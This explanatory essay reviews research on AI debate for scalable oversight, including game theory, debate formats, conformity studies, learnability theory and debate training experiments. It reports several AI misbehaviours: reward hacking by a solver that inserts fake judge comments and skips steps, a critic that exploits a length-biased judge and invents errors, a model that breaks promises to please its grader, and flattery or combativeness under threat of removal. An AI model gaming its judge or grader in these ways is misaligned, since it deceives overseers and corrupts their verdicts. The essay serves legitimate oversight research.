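Babbling is also an equilibrium when Sally has no reason to lie. Sally's average payoff then falls from 1.5 to 0.5, and Rayco's from 2 to 1.5. Neither can do better by changing alone, because Sally's honesty has no effect if Rayco ignores her. Farrell and Rabin think this equilibrium is absurd for people who share a language, because they start from what words usually mean and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe the claim. In the first version of the story, Rayco would ask this and find no reason to doubt Sally.

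In *Lecture 4*, a set of university slides, Wolitzky (2024) gives general results for cheap-talk games with one speaker and one listener. Every such game has a babbling equilibrium. If the two have the same interests, there is also an equilibrium in which the speaker reveals everything. If their interests are completely opposed, no equilibrium is better than babbling for either of them.

In AI debate, the debaters are opposed to each other rather than to the judge, but pure cheap talk still doesn't help the judge, at least when both debaters know the answer. Suppose Alice argues that a sorting program works, Bob argues that it is faulty, and the judge can't run it. Anything they can say when the program works, they can also say when it is faulty. For any given judge, they are therefore playing the same zero-sum game in both cases. Each player's chance of winning a zero-sum game is the same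 in all its equilibria, so Alice wins as often when the program is faulty as when it works.

This changes once the judge can run the program on the list 2, 1, 2. Bob then has a winning move only if the program is faulty. Wolitzky separates cheap talk from verifiable evidence in the same way. In cheap talk, the messages a speaker can send do not depend on the facts.

### Three rewards for a debater

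*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, which Yongqiang Chen and colleagues posted in October 2025 and later revised, uses cheap talk to compare three formats. Two debaters start with different answers to a yes-or-no question and exchange messages, and a judge then decides the answer.

| Format | What each debater tries to maximise |
|---|---|
| Competitive | The probability that the judge picks that debater's answer |
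| Consensus-seeking | The probability that the two debaters end with the same answer |
| Collaborative | The information that the debater's message adds about the true answer |

They liken the competitive format to a persuasion dialogue and the collaborative one to an inquiry.

Information here means mutual information, the average amount by which a message reduces uncertainty. A judge who thinks two answers are equally likely has one bit of uncertainty. A message that settles the question provides one bit of information, one that leaves the judge rightly 90 per cent sure provides about half a bit, and one that leaves the odds even provides none.

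Chen and colleagues prove three propositions about how often an ideal judge, who draws correct conclusions from everything in the transcript, will be wrong:

1. In the worst equilibrium of competitive debate, the judge is wrong exactly as often as without a debate. The judge can always ignore the debaters, so the result can't be worse, and if they babble it can't be better.
2. Consensus-seeking debate passes on only the points on which the debaters agree. Discarding the rest can't help an ideal judge, and it does harm if the lost disagreements would have changed the verdict.
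3. In collaborative debate, the judge is wrong no more often than without a debate, and less often if the messages carry information.

They conclude that collaborative debate is at least as good as consensus-seeking debate, which is at least as good as competitive debate.

### How much the propositions establish

This ranking compares the worst equilibrium of competitive debate with the best equilibria of the other two. Speakers with shared interests can babble too, as Sally and Rayco showed. If Alice and Bob were both rewarded when the judge was right, but the judge ignored them, neither would gain by saying anything useful. Chen and colleagues avoid this because their collaborative reward depends on the information in a message, whether or not the judge uses it. The third proposition therefore amounts to little more than the claim that debaters rewarded for being informative will be informative.

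Competitive debate would be uninformative even in its best equilibrium if the messages were pure cheap talk and both debaters knew the answer. The more important assumption is that the judge can't check anything. Irving and colleagues assumed the opposite, and a debater who can prove a point to the judge has no reason to babble. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their result describes a worst case and that other experiments have found competitive debate informative. Elasky and colleagues review several of those experiments, including Michael and colleagues' experiment with short stories.

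There are also two smaller problems. The step that ranks collaborative debate above consensus-seeking debate compares a full transcript with a shortened version of it, although debaters with different goals would write different transcripts. And information doesn't always make a judge more accurate. A judge might be 90 per cent sure that the program works, and a message might be equally likely to move this to 85 or 95 per cent. The message is informative, but the judge gives the same verdict either way and is still wrong 10 per cent of the time.

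The collaborative reward is also less closely tied to honesty than it looks. A debater who always says the opposite of the truth conveys as much information as one who is always honest, if the judge knows to reverse each statement. Farrell and Rabin describe an equilibrium of this kind, in which Sally says "low" when her ability is high and Rayco understands her.

The greatest obstacle is that a designer has to know the true answer to compute how much a message reveals about it, and an overseer usually doesn't know it. The designer could train debaters on questions with known answers and hope that they behave the same way on other questions. Rewarding both debaters for the judge's confidence instead would bring back the risks of collusion and silence about flaws that Irving and colleagues and Kovařík saw in shared rewards.

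### The collaborative format in practice

Chen and colleagues told existing models to compete, agree or collaborate, but did not train them on any of these rewards. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, trained their debaters on constant-sum rewards. A model may behave differently when it is trained to win than when it is only told to.

In the collaborative format, two models first answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands and there is no debate. If not, the prompt assigns each of them an answer to defend but tells them to seek the truth together. In each turn, a debater has to:

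- name two to four tests that would settle the question and apply them to both sides;
- quote the task's requirements, with a program checking that each quotation is exact;
- state the other side's strongest correct point, and either accept it or explain its limits;
- admit one way in which its own argument might fail;
- give a verdict and its confidence in it, from 0 to 1.

The instructions also tell each debater to supply points that the other has missed. The debaters still have opposed roles, and only their stated purpose has changed. This is close to the "angelic devil's advocate" that Stevens and Cohen wanted for human arguers. The purpose seems to matter more than the individual devices. In one run with Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o-mini, removing checked quotations, stated confidence and self-criticism together lowered the average score only from 86.2 to 85.6.

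That score measures how well the judge detects errors. The debaters examined GPT-4's answers to three tasks: writing a mathematics problem that meets certain requirements, checking claims against evidence, and deciding whether a question is answerable. Each task had 140 answers, and about 62 per cent of them contained an error.

An error detector can fail by missing errors or by raising false alarms. Its recall is the share of faulty answers that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged answers that are really faulty. The F2 score combines the two but gives more weight to recall:

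F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall).

A detector with 90 per cent recall and 60 per cent precision scores about 82 out of 100. With the two figures reversed, it scores about 64.

Here are the average F2 scores over ten runs. The first model in each pair was also the judge.

| Debaters | Collaborative | Consensus-seeking | Competitive | Better model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
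| GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B | 83.5 | 82.1 | 62.1 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o-mini | 83.1 | 82.4 | 71.0 | 81.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Small | 79.4 | 76.9 | 42.9 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Small | 79.8 | 77.2 | 60.8 | 77.3 |

Collaborative debate scored highest of the three formats for every pair, and competitive debate was far behind. Collaborative debate's advantage over a single model was much smaller and depended on the partner. GPT-4o-mini scored lower when paired with Mistral Small, which scored 62.4 alone, than it did without a debate. When two copies of GPT-4o-mini debated, every format did worse than one copy working alone. The collaborative format seems to need two models that make different mistakes.

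Chen and colleagues also found in the transcripts that competitive debaters often misrepresented the task's requirements or made overconfident claims, while consensus-seeking debaters tended to repeat each other.

### What the F2 scores hide

Since most of the answers were faulty, a detector that flagged every one of them without reading any would have had an F2 score of about 89, higher than any average in the table. It is therefore important to know how often each format led the judge to flag an answer. Chen and colleagues also report F1, a score that weighs precision and recall equally, and for any single run the two scores together determine the counts. These are the counts for one run on the task about answerable questions, with GPT-4o-mini debating Llama 3.1 and judging:

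| Method | Faulty answers flagged (of 87) | Sound answers flagged (of 53) | Correct verdicts (of 140) | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative | 78 | 42 | 89 | 83.3 |
| Consensus-seeking | 74 | 39 | 88 | 80.3 |
| Competitive | 32 | 12 | 73 | 40.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 68 | 39 | 82 | 74.7 |
| Flagging everything | 87 | 53 | 87 | 89.1 |

The collaborative judge flagged 90 per cent of the faulty answers but also 79 per cent of the sound ones. The competitive judge flagged 37 per cent of the faulty answers and 23 per cent of the sound ones. Neither judge was good at telling the two apart, and the competitive judge was not clearly worse at it. Most of the difference in F2 comes from how readily each judge flagged answers.

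The evidence against competition is stronger in the debates between GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. On the same task, the judge of the competitive debates flagged only 10 of the 87 faulty answers and 10 of the 53 sound ones, so it was more likely to flag a sound answer than a faulty one. The judge of the collaborative debates flagged 63 of the faulty answers and 28 of the sound ones. Competitive debate seems to have misled the judge and collaborative debate to have helped it.

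Changing the judge affected competitive debate more than collaborative debate. The first two rows of the ten-run table use the same two models but swap which one judges. The collaborative scores differ by less than half a point and the competitive scores by nine. Chen and colleagues think this is because collaborative debaters produce balanced transcripts that any competent judge can assess. Another possible reason is that both judges flagged nearly everything after a collaborative debate. A much weaker judge lowered scores in both formats. When Mistral 7B judged two copies of GPT-4o-mini, the collaborative score fell from 80.9 to 74.4 and the competitive score from 61.2 to 53.2. This test is the closest to scalable oversight because the judge was weaker than the debaters.

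Extra rounds had little effect on collaborative debate but made competitive debate worse. A similar pattern appeared in school mathematics problems, where accuracy is easier to interpret than F2. With 4, 8 and 16 model calls per problem, competitive debate between two small models had accuracies of 88, 47 and 56 per cent, while collaborative debate stayed at about 90 per cent. The better of the two models was already right about 90 per cent of the time on its own, so the benefit of collaboration here was mostly that it didn't lower accuracy.

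### Threatening the loser

In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) put much more pressure on the debaters. Four leading models of the time discussed a task over several rounds. In one condition, the prompt told them they were in a zero-sum game with a single winner and that the loser would be removed from the platform. A separate model scored their answers for what Ma and colleagues call over-competition: boasting, inflammatory language, attacks on other participants and flattery.

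| Task and measure | Ordinary debate | With the threat | With the threat and a fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard search questions: accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Hard search questions: over-competition | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Open research questions: factual accuracy | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Open research questions: over-competition | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays: factual accuracy | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
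| Persuasive essays: over-competition | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

The threat made the models more combative and their answers less accurate, especially on tasks with no single right answer. In the essay task, 81 per cent of the debates drifted off topic, up from 15 per cent, as the models turned to scoring points against each other.

One remedy was a judge who commented on every proposal after each round and scored it for qualities such as correctness and clarity. This reduced over-competition on all three tasks and restored some of the factual accuracy, but accuracy on the search questions halved. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge's comments discouraged the guesses that such questions require. When the judge favoured particular models regardless of their answers, the models flattered the judge more. Letting the models vote on the worst proposal also reduced over-competition, although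 their votes became more aggressive and strategic as the rounds went on.

The threat combined opposed rewards with the prospect of removal, so the experiment can't show which caused the harm. The result is also, again, evidence about how models respond to prompts. The models had presumably learned from human writing how people behave in a fight for survival, and may have imitated that behavior. A fair judge who can assess correctness is a useful remedy in an experiment, but people who need AI debaters because they can't assess the answers themselves would struggle to provide one.

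### Giving up the right answer to agree

Telling models to agree instead avoids the boasting, but they can then talk each other out of correct answers. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) had groups of three models answer questions, read one another's reasoning and answer again, with a majority vote at the end. On common-sense questions, discussion lowered the accuracy of all ten groups. The worst result was on a general-knowledge test, where the accuracy of a group of one Llama and two weaker Mistral models fell from 40 to 28 per cent. Some groups improved, mainly on mathematics, but models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

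Wynn and colleagues then told the models that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise it. The harmful changes didn't decrease, and in many cases they increased. So models told to value the truth may still follow the group. This is a reason not to treat a collaborative prompt as equivalent to a collaborative reward.

Models also change their answers without any pressure from others. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five copies of GPT-4o on questions where the copies disagreed. When asked to reconsider alone, the copies changed 37 per cent of their answers. After seeing the others' answers, they switched to another copy's answer in 29 per cent of the cases where they had kept their own. Of these switches, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. When at least one other copy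 had the right answer, copies that were wrong were more likely to adopt it than copies that were right were to abandon theirs.

Influence from others can therefore be useful, but the group gained little from it. Majority votes were right 77.35 per cent of the time both when the copies had read one another's reasoning and when each had reconsidered alone, although the discussion used 57 per cent more text.

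Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, found that agreement also becomes weaker evidence. Compared with reconsidering alone, discussion made unanimous wrong answers more common by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points in three small models. To measure how much independent evidence three votes contain, they used the formula

n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the voters' being right. If they make unrelated errors, ρ is 0 and the three votes count as three. If they are always right or wrong together, ρ is 1 and the votes count as one. After twelve rounds of discussion, three models were worth between 1.02 and 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when they worked alone.

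The same experiment casts doubt on the reasons models give for changing their minds, because much of the reasoning in the transcript came after the decision it was supposed to explain. Batra and colleagues made models answer after reading the others' messages but before writing any reasoning. Of the answers that Qwen3.5-9B went on to change in discussion, 65 per cent had already changed at that point, compared with 22 per cent of those it changed when reconsidering alone.

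A group that stops as soon as everyone agrees will often stop at a mistake. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), 24 per cent of 1,963 questions on which models first disagreed ended in a unanimous wrong answer by the third round. In one test in *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), at least one copy of Llama 3.1 8B gave the right answer 69 per cent of the time, but the group finished with it only 45 per cent of the time. Conformity does not explain all of that gap, because a right answer can be a lucky guess that the group has no reason to trust. If three people each guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 58 per cent of the time.

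Models that conform may not have been persuaded. *Silent Dissent* (2026) used questions that require an intermediate fact, such as identifying a country before naming its capital. Scripted participants then unanimously gave a wrong answer that depended on a different intermediate fact. The researchers examined the models' internal activity as they answered and found that three of the four models tested still represented the fact behind their original answer when they gave in.

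How often a model gave in to the majority could depend heavily on whether it could see its earlier answer. Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8 per cent of questions when it could see that answer, and on 89 per cent when the researchers hid it. For this model, a record of its own answer, much like one of Hamblin's commitment stores, was enough to stop it giving in most of the time, without any reward for winning.

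## When opposed debaters learn less than cooperating ones

Most mathematical guarantees for AI debate concern debaters who already know how the judge decides. Li and colleagues, for example, let both debaters look up the judge's answer to any question while they plan their moves. Debaters in training have to learn how the judge decides from its verdicts, and training may never find a winning strategy even if one exists. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. One of the paper's four main claims is that training has come close to an equilibrium, but it gives only weak evidence that training can do so in a realistic time.

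*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) treats debate as a learning problem and concludes that opposed debaters can learn much less than cooperating ones. Its main example supports this conclusion less well than it first appears to.

### Learning from verdicts alone

In their model, the debaters have a list of judges they might be facing but don't know which one is real. For each judge on the list, the true answer to a question is the one that Alice can always get from that judge if she argues well enough, whatever Bob replies. So by learning about the judge, the debaters also learn which answers are true. Each round goes like this:

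1. The environment poses a question with two possible answers.
2. Alice proposes one of them.
3. Alice and Bob take turns making arguments, up to a fixed number.
4. The judge announces which answer the debate supports.
5. The environment records the true answer but never reveals it.

Alice makes a mistake in a round when she proposes the false answer. She can still win if Bob argues badly, and she can lose with the true answer if she argues badly herself.

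### Loss and regret

Alice loses when the verdict differs from her answer, and Bob loses when it agrees with her answer, so exactly one of them loses each round and their rewards are opposed. But Bob cannot avoid losing when Alice gives the true answer and supports it with arguments that no reply can defeat. Lechner and colleagues therefore measure his regret, which is his losses minus these unavoidable ones. Alice's regret equals her losses, because she would never have to lose if she knew the judge.

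The two regrets together limit the number of mistakes. Suppose that in 100 rounds Alice loses 10 and Bob loses 90, and that 85 of Bob's losses were unavoidable. Alice's regret is 10 and Bob's is 5. She gave the true answer in all 85 rounds that Bob could not have won, so she made at most 15 mistakes, which is the sum of the regrets.

Regret usually means something else in game theory. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, measure it by comparing a player's total reward with what the player would have earned by repeating the best single move in every round. If both players of a zero-sum game keep this regret low, their average play approaches an equilibrium. Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan (2025), in *The Hidden Game Problem*, study games in which only a few of the possible moves are good, much as only a few strings of words make a sensible argument,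 and show how players can find those moves without trying all the others. In both papers, the debaters have a fixed table of payoffs and a way to look up good replies. Neither paper addresses whether the equilibrium answer is true, which is why Lechner and colleagues count mistakes instead.

### A wrong answer that nobody challenges

Their first example has one question, which the environment repeats every round. Suppose the question is whether A's program sorts every list, and the true answer is no. Alice can argue from the code or from test results. One of these arguments is conclusive for this judge, meaning that the verdict is then true whatever Bob says. If she uses the other, the judge believes Bob. The debaters know all this, but they don't know the true answer or which argument is conclusive, so there are four possible judges. Here are the verdicts if the code is conclusive:

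| Alice's answer and argument | Verdict if Bob agrees with her | Verdict if Bob contradicts her |
|---|---|---|
| No, from the code | No | No |
| No, from the tests | No | Yes |
| Yes, from the code | No | No |
| Yes, from the tests | Yes | No |

Alice picks one of the four combinations at random and keeps it until the verdict goes against her. Then she discards it and picks another. No other strategy gives her a lower expected loss in the worst case.

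Suppose Bob also chooses his strategy by its worst-case loss. Whatever he chooses, in the worst case Alice argues irrefutably every time and he loses every round, so all his strategies tie, including agreeing with everything Alice says. If he does that and she starts with "yes, from the tests", her wrong answer will stand forever. She has a one-in-four chance of starting this way, so on average she is wrong in at least a quarter of the rounds. She can also reach the same combination after "yes, from the code" fails, which raises the long-run average to a third.

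Minimising regret breaks the tie. Bob has no regret if he always contradicts Alice, because he then wins every round that he could have won. Only "no, from the code" survives his objections. Alice tries an average of 1.5 other combinations before she finds it, so she makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average. (The exact average is one, because some of the failed combinations contain the true answer.)

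This repair doesn't require a new reward. In every row of the table, Bob does at least as well by contradicting Alice as by agreeing with her, and in two rows he does better. Rewarding a model for each win would therefore favor contradicting her too. The problem is that the worst-case loss is the same whether a critic never objects or always does.

### Opponents who keep guessing

In the next example, even opponents who minimise their worst-case regret do badly. There is one special question, e, and infinitely many numbered questions. The true answer to every numbered question is no, and the debaters know this. Alice again has two arguments. On a numbered question, one guarantees the verdict "no" and the other lets Bob choose the verdict, but which is which varies from question to question without any pattern. On e, the judge gives the true answer whatever anyone argues, but the debaters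 don't know that answer at first.

Lechner and colleagues' Theorem 10 compares two ways of playing this game. Cooperating debaters answer "no" to all the numbered questions. They guess the first time they meet e and repeat the judge's verdict after that, so they make at most one mistake. Opposed debaters who minimise their worst-case regret can be wrong in half of all rounds, on average.

In the appendix's proof, all of these mistakes occur on e. On the numbered questions, Alice answers "no" and picks an argument at random. Bob contradicts her, so she loses about half the time, but her answer is always right. If every question is a new numbered one, no strategy can guarantee her a lower average loss. Her best possible worst-case regret is therefore half the number of rounds, and any strategy that never does worse counts as optimal, even if she tosses a coin every time e comes up. If the environment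 then asks e in every round, Alice is wrong half the time, although the judge told her the true answer in the first round.

Alice could remember that verdict without Bob's help. If she repeated it whenever e came up, her worst-case regret would be the same as before and she would make at most one mistake, even against an opponent who contradicted her at every opportunity. So the theorem shows that worst-case regret has the same weakness as worst-case loss, because one very hard set of questions makes good and bad strategies look equally good. It doesn't show that opposition prevents the debaters from learning, although the paper's introduction suggests that it does.

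Ordinary rewards for winning would distinguish them. On e, Alice wins every round after the first if she repeats the verdict, but only half of those rounds if she guesses. On the numbered questions, answering "no" wins about half the time, while answering "yes" never wins if Bob replies "no". These opposed rewards favour the true answer in both cases.

### How hard a judge is to learn

Lechner and colleagues measure how hard learning is for cooperating debaters by the debate learning dimension, which is the number of mistakes the environment can force on the best possible pair if they don't randomise. The calculation uses trees that contain a verdict and a next question for everything the debaters might do, with each path consistent with at least one judge on the list. At the end of a path, several judges may still be possible, and each implies a set of true answers. The environment picks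 the set that makes the greatest number of the debaters' answers wrong. The debaters take the path with the fewest wrong answers, and the dimension is the largest value of this minimum across all trees.

In ordinary online learning, the learner sees the true answer after each prediction. The corresponding measure there is the Littlestone dimension, which *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) extends to learners who randomise. Debaters never see the true answer, so they must track how many mistakes they would have made under each remaining possibility.

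This can make a simple question hard. Suppose the same yes-or-no question comes up every round, and the debaters can choose from twelve arguments. Either the true answer is no and the judge always says no, or it is yes and the judge says yes only when a debater uses one particular argument. A learner who saw the true answer would make at most one mistake. Cooperating debaters can try two new arguments each round, so they need six rounds to try them all. If they alternate between "yes" and "no" during those rounds, they make three mistakes, and they can't guarantee fewer. The dimension is therefore 3, and it would be d with 4d arguments.

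This example also suggests one way opposition could slow learning. In each round, one opponent wants the verdict to be no, and that debater's safest move is to repeat an argument that has already failed. The opponents would then try only about one new argument per round and need about twelve rounds instead of six. This slowdown matters, but it is much smaller than the gap in Theorem 10.

### When some verdicts are wrong

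Wrong verdicts can lead even cooperating debaters to make many mistakes. Suppose the judge in the twelve-argument example can give up to k wrong verdicts, and says "no" the first k times a debater uses the crucial argument. The debaters then have to try every argument k + 1 times before they can rule out "yes", which takes 6(k + 1) rounds. Until then either answer could be true, and at least half of the debaters' proposals would be wrong under one of the two answers. Without randomising, they can't guarantee fewer than 3(k + 1) mistakes, which is 33 if k is 10. Lechner and colleagues prove that the damage is on the order of d times k in examples of this kind, even for debaters who randomise. The damage is this large because the judge gives the wrong verdicts on the crucial argument, where a correct verdict would have settled the question.

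They also show how to keep the expected number of mistakes below 16kd for any list of judges. The debaters run 4k copies of the best learning method and propose the answer most copies give. Each round, they pick one copy at random to supply the arguments, and only that copy receives the verdict. At most k copies can ever receive a wrong verdict. When the majority is wrong, at least 2k copies are wrong, and at least k of these have received only correct verdicts. So the debaters have at least a one-in-four chance of picking a copy that is wrong but can still learn reliably. Each such copy can make at most d mistakes in the rounds it learns from.

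Ordinary learners handle errors in their feedback much better than debaters do. Filmus and colleagues show that if the best available rule disagrees with k of the labels, a learner who randomises can keep the expected number of mistakes to k plus a remainder that grows more slowly than k. In the long run, such a learner is wrong about as often as the labels are, whereas debaters may be wrong several times as often as the judge.

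The direction of the judge's errors matters as well as their number. In another of Lechner and colleagues' examples, all the questions have the same true answer, and each debater has two arguments. The judge gives the true answer for three of the four combinations of arguments and the false one for the fourth, and which combination that is varies between questions. Debaters who argue at random and propose the most common verdict so far make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they continue. But if the judge also gives the false answer in a random third of the rounds, whatever the arguments, it gives the true answer with probability 2/3 × 3/4, or one half. The debaters then learn nothing from the verdicts and are wrong half the time.

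If the judge tossed a coin in those rounds instead, the true answer would come up two times in three, and the debaters could still find it. Buhl and colleagues likewise expect random errors to "wash out" in training and consider only systematic ones dangerous. Whether real judges' errors lean in one direction is an empirical question.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes tolerating systematic errors by letting Bob overrule the judge on a small share of questions. Alice can then win only with an argument that would still hold with that many errors, wherever they fell. The difficulty is deciding which set of questions to measure that share over. People might be wrong about 1 per cent of the questions they normally meet but about most of the unusual ones that debaters learn to ask them.

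### What the cooperating debaters want

Lechner and colleagues recommend more work on training cooperating debaters, but they assume that these debaters want to propose true answers, which is what oversight is supposed to achieve. The designer doesn't know the true answers, so it is hard to reward debaters for avoiding mistakes, just as it is hard to reward them for informative messages. The designer could instead program the best learning method directly, but that would require a list of possible judges. The lists in these examples follow simple patterns, and nobody has such a list for human judges.

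A shared reward based on the verdict would allow the collusion that Irving and colleagues feared. In the example about A's program, Alice and Bob could settle on the answer "yes, from the tests", with Bob agreeing, and collect the reward every round. The better they understood the judge, the sooner they would find an answer that earned the reward.

Some evidence suggests that training can push models towards pleasing whatever scores them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents about what its grader rewards, then gave the copies a task they could complete only by breaking a promise. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing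 the task, and 9 per cent when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. These models were not debaters, but as training went on they became more responsive to what they were told the grader rewarded. Two debaters like this who shared a reward would probably cooperate to please the judge, whether or not that led to true answers.

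## What happens when debaters are trained against a weak judge

Opposed debaters have as much reason to please the judge as debaters who share a reward, because the verdict determines their rewards. But each also gains by exposing the other's tricks. Whether this keeps their rewards consistent with the truth depends on what they learn, and researchers have begun to test this by training debaters.

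The first experiments tested whether debate helps a judge, without training anyone to win. Parrish and colleagues reported in 2022 that one or two turns of debate did not help people answer hard questions about short stories. Longer debates between people did help judges in a study by Michael and colleagues, and Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that judges became more accurate as AI debaters became more persuasive. Those judges couldn't read the stories. Kenton and colleagues got mixed results when judges could see everything the debaters saw.

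Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, then trained a small model to win debates about such stories against copies of itself. This raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, while training a lone consultant to persuade the judge did not improve it. But the judge was nearly as accurate after reading separate speeches by two consultants for opposite answers. More of the benefit therefore came from reading both sides than from the debaters' replies to each other.

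In most of these experiments, the researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend. Kenton and colleagues also let a debater choose its answer, but they did not train the debaters. So none of the experiments could show whether training improves a debater's own answers, which are what a developer wants to keep.

### Training a solver and a critic together

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported an experiment in which the solver, Alice, chose her own answer. Alice and the critic, Bob, were the same model, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, given different instructions. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The judge could solve 66.7 per cent of them by itself, and the debaters' model started slightly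 below that level but soon passed it.

As described earlier, Alice's reward was r, her share of the judge's eight votes, and Bob's was 1 − r. Both could reason in private before writing, so the judge saw only Alice's solution and Bob's short critique. Training adjusted the model in both roles. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only to measure progress, because a developer who had them could reward the model for matching them and would not need a judge.

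The study compared debate with two other methods. In the single-player baseline, the judge read Alice's solution with no critique. This is a form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which trains one model on another's verdicts. Only the third method rewarded Alice for matching the true answer, which gives a rough upper limit on what any judge could achieve.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
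|---|---|
| Alice alone, rewarded by the judge | 72.6% |
| Alice and Bob, rewarded by the judge | 74.7% |
| Alice alone, rewarded for true answers | 77.3% |

Replacing the judge with true answers raised the peak from 72.6 to 77.3, a gain of 4.7 points. Adding Bob raised it from 72.6 to 74.7, a gain of 2.1 points, so debate recovered about 45 per cent of the gap.

That percentage is less certain than the ranking because it depends on a ceiling from a single training run, while the baseline had three runs and debate had four. If the true ceiling were one point lower, the same improvement would recover 57 per cent of the gap, and if it were one point higher, 37 per cent. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87 per cent probability that debate's peak is higher than the baseline's, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

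### Why a stable judge matters more than the peak

The larger difference appeared after Alice's accuracy peaked. In the baseline, her accuracy then fell while her reward kept rising. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit errors in whatever computes its reward. Under debate, her accuracy stayed near its peak.

To see what was happening to the judge, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 if the verdicts always match the truth and 0 if they are unrelated to it. Let a and b be the numbers of right answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and let c and d be the same for wrong answers. Then

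MCC = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)).

Suppose Alice solves 75 problems out of 100 and then, without getting any better at mathematics, learns to sound more authoritative:

| | Right answers accepted (of 75) | Wrong answers accepted (of 25) | Alice's average reward | Correct verdicts | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 65 | 10 | 0.75 | 80 | 0.47 |
| After | 72 | 22 | 0.94 | 75 | 0.15 |

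Her reward rises by a quarter. The judge's accuracy drops only slightly because most of her answers are right anyway, but its verdicts are now of very little use for telling which ones are right. In the experiment, the judge's MCC fell steadily in the baseline but stayed stable for much longer under debate.

The baseline Alice used crude tricks. She inserted fake comments from the judge or from Bob, although there was no Bob in the baseline. About 90 per cent of her solutions contained these by 30 per cent of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60 per cent. She also skipped steps and declared problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

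Such tricks also carry over easily to new problems. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training problems, the model that learned from true answers did much worse on new problems than on familiar ones. Models that learned from the judge had a smaller gap in reward between familiar and new problems, probably because the judge makes the same mistakes on many problems, while each problem may need its own mathematics.

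A developer without true answers can't see when accuracy peaks, and so would reach the baseline's 72.6 per cent only by happening to stop training at the right moment. With debate, stopping late lowers accuracy only slightly. This matters more than two extra points at the peak, particularly for work such as open-ended research, where nobody has true answers to check against.

The comparison does not fully isolate Bob's contribution. Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate four times lower for debate, and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Slower learning could by itself delay reward hacking, and a baseline slowed to the same degree would help separate the two effects. But slower learning is unlikely to be the whole explanation. When the researchers matched each version of Alice against earlier and later versions of Bob, both seemed to stop improving by about 40 per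 cent of the way through training, and Alice's accuracy held up after that. They also saw no clear sign of the cycle that Irving and colleagues feared, in which debaters forget how to refute lies and then start lying again.

### How the critic learned to win

Bob also exploited the judge, which was biased towards length. In preliminary runs without a word limit, his critiques kept getting longer until he won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report in a blog post on the experiment that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. They solved this by penalising critiques above a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, without limiting Bob's private reasoning. Even with the 150-word limit, his critiques became more aggressive, with bold type and emphatic language, but Alice's accuracy remained stable.

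The 150-word limit has a drawback, because some errors take longer to explain. Kenton and colleagues expect debaters to hack the judge unless the designer imposes some restriction of this kind. To succeed, their experiment therefore needed both opposed rewards and a rule that kept one side from winning too easily.

They also tried two sets of instructions for Bob. The "honest broker" instructions told him to put the truth first and to confirm Alice's solution if he found no important flaw. The "incentive-aligned" instructions told him to give the strongest evidence against her. If he found no error, he was to direct the judge to the part that most needed checking, without admitting that the solution looked correct. Bob's reward was 1 − r under both sets of instructions.

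After training, the two Bobs behaved the same way. Early on, Bob often conceded that Alice was right, but by the end he rarely did, because of how he was rewarded. If he confirms a correct solution and the judge accepts it on all eight votes, he gets nothing, but if he complains that the problem doesn't specify whether its numbers are real or complex, and this turns one vote against the solution, he gets 0.125. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, telling untrained models to collaborate changed how they argued, but here training on a competitive reward erased the effect of a cooperative instruction.

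Training also led Alice to ignore the researchers' instruction to give wrong answers. She followed it at first, and sometimes revealed it, but later solved the problems and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. When Bob was told to mislead the judge, he kept inventing errors, at least with a weakened judge, because training also rewarded him for it.

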